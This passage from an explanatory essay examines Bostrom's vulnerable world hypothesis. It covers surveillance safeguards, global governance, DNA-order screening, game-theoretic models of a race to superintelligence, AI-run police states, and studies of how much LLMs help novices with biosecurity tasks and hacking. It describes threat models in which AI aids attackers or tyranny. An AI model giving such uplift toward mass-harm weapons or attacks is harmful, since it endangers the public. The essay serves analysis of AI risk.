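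He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This is turnkey totalitarianism, and he acknowledges that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if worse people came to power.

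The proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission for the system to operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible. Bostrom thinks cryptography might make such a system effective at its official task and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely this is in practice.

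Requiring several parties to agree makes abuse harder, but it also makes it harder to act quickly. Suppose five parties must all agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming under the control of a would-be tyrant. If those chances are independent, the tyrant has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of controlling all five. But if each party has a 95 per cent chance of approving in time during a real emergency, all five will do so only 77 per cent of the time. The independence is also doubtful, because a government strong enough to take over one party could probably put pressure on the others, and cryptography can enforce the five-party rule but can't prevent that pressure.

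Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism by making a worse project in a crisis unnecessary. He may be right, since governments tend to pass harsh measures after attacks. But a government that wanted harsher measures in a crisis could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one.

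### Why policing would also need global governance

If one release of a disease could kill billions, surveillance would protect people only if every country watched its citizens. A single country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would give attackers somewhere to work, so some authority would have to make it comply. Bostrom compares such a country, even if its government is admirable in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

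Surveillance at home is even less useful when governments are the danger. If striking first were safe, each state might control its own people perfectly and still have a reason to attack. Bostrom thinks better surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify, but could just as well make war more likely. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom's solution is a global authority that orders all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspects them as intrusively as necessary. The authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild its arsenal.

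Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, the authority could be a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. It need not be democratic, or even an international organization. This makes the remedy easier to imagine, but it also shows that the argument by itself does little to protect against a bad world government.

Bostrom holds that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against them. It supports only the powers to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to resolve disputes that could devastate civilization. It does not support monitoring political opinions or ordinary crime, although a system built for the narrower purpose could monitor both.

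He was still undecided in the later interview. He told Greenberg that he instinctively sided with "the punks" against the state, but that he didn't know what would make the future go best. Asked for a good version of universal monitoring, he described a village or a kibbutz, where everyone knows how everyone else behaves and a fraud can't just move on to the next victim. The comparison overlooks that the wearer of a freedom tag, unlike a villager, can't watch the officer back and, if the system is worldwide, can't leave.

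### Is stronger government the greater danger?

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, partly because he thinks they are already well known. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson objects that anyone who looks for new advantages of strong government should also look for new dangers. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", because extreme but unlikely scenarios can support more government or less and are very hard to weigh against one another.

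Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He says he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He cites Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who remarked that an index of weapons' lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

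A flat trend wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because a black ball could cause a sudden jump. In 1940, a chart of the most destructive bombs would have been little help in predicting Hiroshima. But if decades of progress in chemistry, biology and computing haven't made lone attackers much deadlier, that is some evidence that easy mass destruction is rarer than Bostrom's examples suggest. Bostrom ties the strength of his case for surveillance to the probability of the hypothesis, so Hanson's point weakens that case.

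In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes new dangers from a world government, which might decay, lead civilization to destroy itself, or forbid people to settle space. He had hoped that tying government to widely shared long-term goals might prevent a collapse, but then saw a worse possibility in a very competent world government with bad values.

Econlib (2005) published a related argument about how totalitarian governments end. Such a government needs successors who will keep it going. If it exists alongside free countries, it must either let future leaders learn from them, which may destroy those leaders' faith in the system, or fall behind. Under a world government, there would be no free countries to learn from or fall behind. By the same argument, any technology that solves the succession problem is a great danger, and a device that records everything a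 future leader says would be a very good way to find the disloyal ones.

This matters especially for Bostrom, because by his own definition a permanent global tyranny is an existential catastrophe, while the death of 15 per cent of humanity probably isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of devastation this century is 20 per cent, that one such disaster in ten would permanently ruin humanity's future, and that surveillance would prevent all of them. Surveillance would then remove 2 percentage points of existential risk, but if it also added a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, it would increase existential risk overall. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might still accept surveillance, because it would probably save a great many of them, but it should be much harder to accept for someone who gives great weight to the long future, as Bostrom does in his expected-value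 argument.

Bostrom grants that a world government captured by a bad ideology could mean "game over for political progress", but he says some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth taking to protect civilization. That could be right, but it depends on how the two risks compare, and he doesn't estimate either.

### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make attacks fail rather than watch everyone who might attempt one. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) quotes the freedom tag passage as an example of the centralized approach he opposes. He agrees with Bostrom that protective technologies should be developed first, but wants ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

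His main objection is that the authority is often the source of the danger. He points out that governments funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. The origin of Covid is still disputed, but the objection doesn't depend on it, since governments also built the nuclear weapons in Bostrom's examples.

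Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and pocket devices detect the virus from a single breath. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when the device warns them and stay home if they test positive, and the disease disappears within two months.

If that 60 per cent stopped infecting others entirely, the outbreak would shrink only if each case would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 people. For a disease as contagious as measles, at around 15 people per case, the filters would have to prevent more than five in six infections before anyone put on a mask. That isn't impossible, but it is much harder than stopping a disease like seasonal flu. Clean air also wouldn't protect anyone from an easily made nuclear bomb, against which Bostrom thinks there may be no defence.

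Buterin thinks the most compelling criticism is that dangerous AI may arrive before the defences are ready. He would start with legal liability for harm. If convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might keep running only if three international bodies all signed a weekly approval.

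This is also a system of control built in advance by people who hope not to use it. But the approval would apply to every chip or none, so the signatories couldn't use it to silence a particular dissident or company. They could still threaten to stop everyone's machines, but that is a much clumsier way to oppress people than making everyone wear a camera around their neck.

### Watching DNA suppliers instead of everyone

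In practice, Bostrom would start with narrower measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. One is to keep machines that make DNA out of general circulation and have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order. A researcher would send a company the sequence she wants, and the company would check it against known dangerous sequences and check that she has a legitimate reason to order it before making the DNA.

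This has a big advantage over the Panopticon, because governments would have to watch a few companies rather than 8 billion people. A false alarm would usually delay an order rather than lead to a visit from the police. Amateur biologists would lose some freedom to experiment at home, but Bostrom doubts that hobbies such as making house plants glow in the dark are worth giving unsupervised people the tools of genetic engineering.

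The protection is only partial, because a screening list can't include a danger that nobody has recognized, and a machine small enough for a laboratory bench lets its owner avoid the companies. Bostrom also notes that existing American controls on dangerous pathogens focus on physical samples, although information and techniques increasingly matter more. Without global coordination, he adds, attackers can look for a country with weaker rules.

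Rules on DNA orders have been patchy even within the United States. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, but it didn't bind other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

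## Where does superintelligence fit into the argument?

Screening DNA orders would cover only one of the fields where a black ball might appear. Another is AI, Bostrom's best-known subject, but he and Harris hardly discuss it in the 2019 episode. Harris says that *Superintelligence* has shaped everything said about AI on the podcast, then postpones the subject to the end, if there is time. The official summary doesn't list AI, so they probably didn't return to it at any length.

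Bostrom did consider superintelligence important. The next month he told Business Insider that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, as Al-Sibai (2025) recalls in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. In the vulnerable world paper, AI appears mostly in the notes, both as a technology rivals might launch before it is safe and as a tool of surveillance and repression.

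### The race to build it

Bostrom counts an unsafe race to superintelligence as a type-2a vulnerability, like the safe first strike. He does so because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take bigger risks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies are building superintelligence and the rival is a few weeks behind the leader. If the leader launches now, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, but another year of safety work would cut that to 5 per cent. The rival is less careful and would launch at a risk of 30 per cent. Each company values its own success at 100, the other's success at 40 and a catastrophe at 0.

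| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Expected value to the leader | Expected value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader launches now | 20% | 80 | 32 |
| Leader waits, rival launches | 30% | 28 | 70 |
| Both wait a year, then leader launches | 5% | 95 | 38 |

Both companies do better if both wait than if the leader launches now. But once the leader waits, the rival gets 70 by launching and 38 by holding back. The leader therefore launches, and the world runs a 20 per cent risk instead of a 5 per cent one.

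Waiting makes sense for the leader only if it is at least 78 per cent sure the rival will wait too. If it valued the rival's success as highly as its own, it would need to be only 40 per cent sure. But even a leader that cared only about safety would launch if it were certain the rival was about to, because a 20 per cent risk is better than a 30 per cent one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, has a more general model of such a race. The danger in this model can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows how far behind it is has more reason to gamble on catching up.

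Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the AI model Claude, describes a dilemma much like the leader's in the example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it means losing its benefits or leaving it to authoritarian powers. He warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", and he wants developers to improve their models more slowly. In the example, that would mean both companies agreeing to wait. Both would gain from the agreement, but the rival would gain more by breaking it.

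AI could also upset the standoff between nuclear powers. Bostrom cites researchers who argued in 2017 that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones were eroding deterrence, especially for countries with small arsenals. That would bring the real world closer to his "safe first strike" scenario.

### Police who never refuse an order

Surveillance on the scale of the High-tech Panopticon would be impossible without AI. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 guards working 40 hours a week each. Watching 8 billion people would take about 34 billion guards. Bostrom's price of about $140 per person per year makes sense only if software does nearly all the watching.

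Bostrom thinks societies could gradually end up with such a system without governments deciding to build it, as people accept monitoring that is convenient or profitable, such as the tracking behind targeted advertising.

Software also removes a political limit on rulers, the need to keep human police and soldiers loyal. In one note, Bostrom imagines a ruler with a centralized AI police force and robots in place of workers. Today, a ruler who killed a large part of the population would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. Bostrom's imagined ruler might avoid both, and if several regimes killed on that scale, the deaths could reach the paper's threshold for devastation.

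Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt this scenario. If AI police could keep the ruler in power, the ruler would have less reason to kill anyone, and a rich automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living for a small share of its income. This is a fair argument about rulers who want only power and comfort, but it doesn't cover those who kill out of hatred or ideology. It also gives no reason to doubt that tyranny would continue, and a government that keeps its people well fed and can't be overthrown might last a very long time.

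### Does AI make lone attackers more dangerous?

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom's main worry about individuals is that better biological tools will let amateurs do what once took a professional laboratory. AI has since become a second way for this to happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that specialized systems short of superintelligence could give more people the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons.

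Two controlled studies published in 2026 measured how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Some novices had LLMs and the rest had only the internet. Those with LLMs were about four times as accurate. On three of the four problem sets for which there were expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

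In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either LLMs or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

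The most likely reason for the difference is that laboratory work takes manual skill and practice, which people can't get from a chatbot's description. But the second trial could easily have missed a real effect. If LLMs raised the share of people who finished from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The participants also used models from the summer of 2025, and today's are much stronger.

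For a type-1 vulnerability, even a modest effect could matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, without AI, that someone releases a disease that kills billions. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 14 per cent, and if it made each attempt four times as likely to succeed, to about 34 per cent. Nobody has shown that better answers on a test raise the success rate of real attacks by anything like as much. The studies also don't provide the data that Robin Hanson asked for in 2018, since they measure skill rather than harm.

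In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The organizations were to use the model to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

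In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations therefore had a head start of about two months. This is a small case of differential technological development, because defenders got the tool before most potential attackers did.

A head start helps defenders more in computing than in biology. A model that helps an attacker exploit a software flaw can also help a defender find and fix it, and the fix protects everyone who installs the update from that attack. A vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. The weak point is installation, since many hospitals and factories run old software for years.

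Hacking also differs from easy nukes in how much harm each attack does. No known cyberattack has come close to causing civilizational devastation. Bostrom points out that hackers already show many of the motives he expects of people with easy nukes, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, but he thinks far fewer people would be willing to destroy a city than to hack. So Mythos is good evidence that AI can suddenly make attackers more capable, but weak evidence that hacking is a black ball.

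### The danger of waiting

Bostrom returned to the podcast in September 2024 for episode 385, *AI Utopia*, after publishing *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. The episode's listed topics include "the twin concerns about the failure of alignment and the failure to make progress" (Harris, 2024). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

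The second concern was already in the 2019 paper, where Bostrom says that a permanent halt to technology would be an existential catastrophe. In a note, he also describes a "bleeding world", which loses so much value through ordinary ageing, death and suffering that delay is a disaster. On that view, natural causes could be a bigger problem than dangerous inventions.

The 2026 working paper develops this idea. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching increases life expectancy when

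(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Many people would also refuse to stake the life they have on a longer one, and Bostrom finds that allowing for this makes somewhat longer waits worthwhile.

The choice is not only between launching now and never, because safety work can reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

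(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With his death rates, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the answer is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait is only eight months.

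But the model overstates near-term deaths from waiting. It converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent. With that rate, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk falls to about 6 per cent, which takes roughly a decade if it starts at 20 per cent.

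Counting future generations makes a much larger difference. At a risk of 6 per cent, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. With the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's earlier estimate, that reduction would save an expected 60 trillion lives, compared with 62 million deaths during the wait. In a footnote, Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he explained that he had left that analysis for future work "which might never get done".

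The 2026 paper does not revise the vulnerable world hypothesis, but its emphasis is very different. In 2019 Bostrom said little about the drawbacks of strong government. He now lists a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism as one of the ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. He still thinks that a ban without tight worldwide enforcement would leave AI to secret programmes and the least cooperative states, which is the problem that led him to global governance.

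Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. They should then be ready to pause for months or perhaps a few years before fully deploying it, because safety researchers learn fastest when they can test the real system. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for this pause, since that needs no new authority. But he says current leads are only a few months at most, and the leader in the race example has almost no lead. For close races, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to verify compliance.

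The mathematician Olle Häggström once wrote that *Superintelligence* might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. He now describes Bostrom's 2026 paper as an argument for "AI accelerationism", which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His description is fair to the first half of Bostrom's advice, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best policy is to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would.

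In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules and that investors from around the world be able to buy shares in them. This could weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier example, the rival launches because the leader's success is worth only 40 to it. If shares in the leader raised that to 80, the rival would get 76 by waiting and 70 by launching, so it would wait without anyone forcing it to. But the shares are worth that much only if the rival trusts the leader to honour them, and shareholders' rights would be very hard to enforce against a company that controlled a superintelligence.
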